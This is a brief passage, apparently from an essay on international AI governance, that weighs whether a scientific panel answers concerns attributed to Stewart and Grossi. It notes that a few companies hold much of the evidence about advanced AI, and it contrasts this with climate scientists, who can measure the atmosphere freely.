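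A scientific panel is a reasonable response to Stewart, who thought governments had to agree on the danger before they could act on it. The panel could therefore lead to an inspectorate as easily as replace one. But it only partly answers Grossi's complaint, because a few companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI and the panel can't make them share it. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission.
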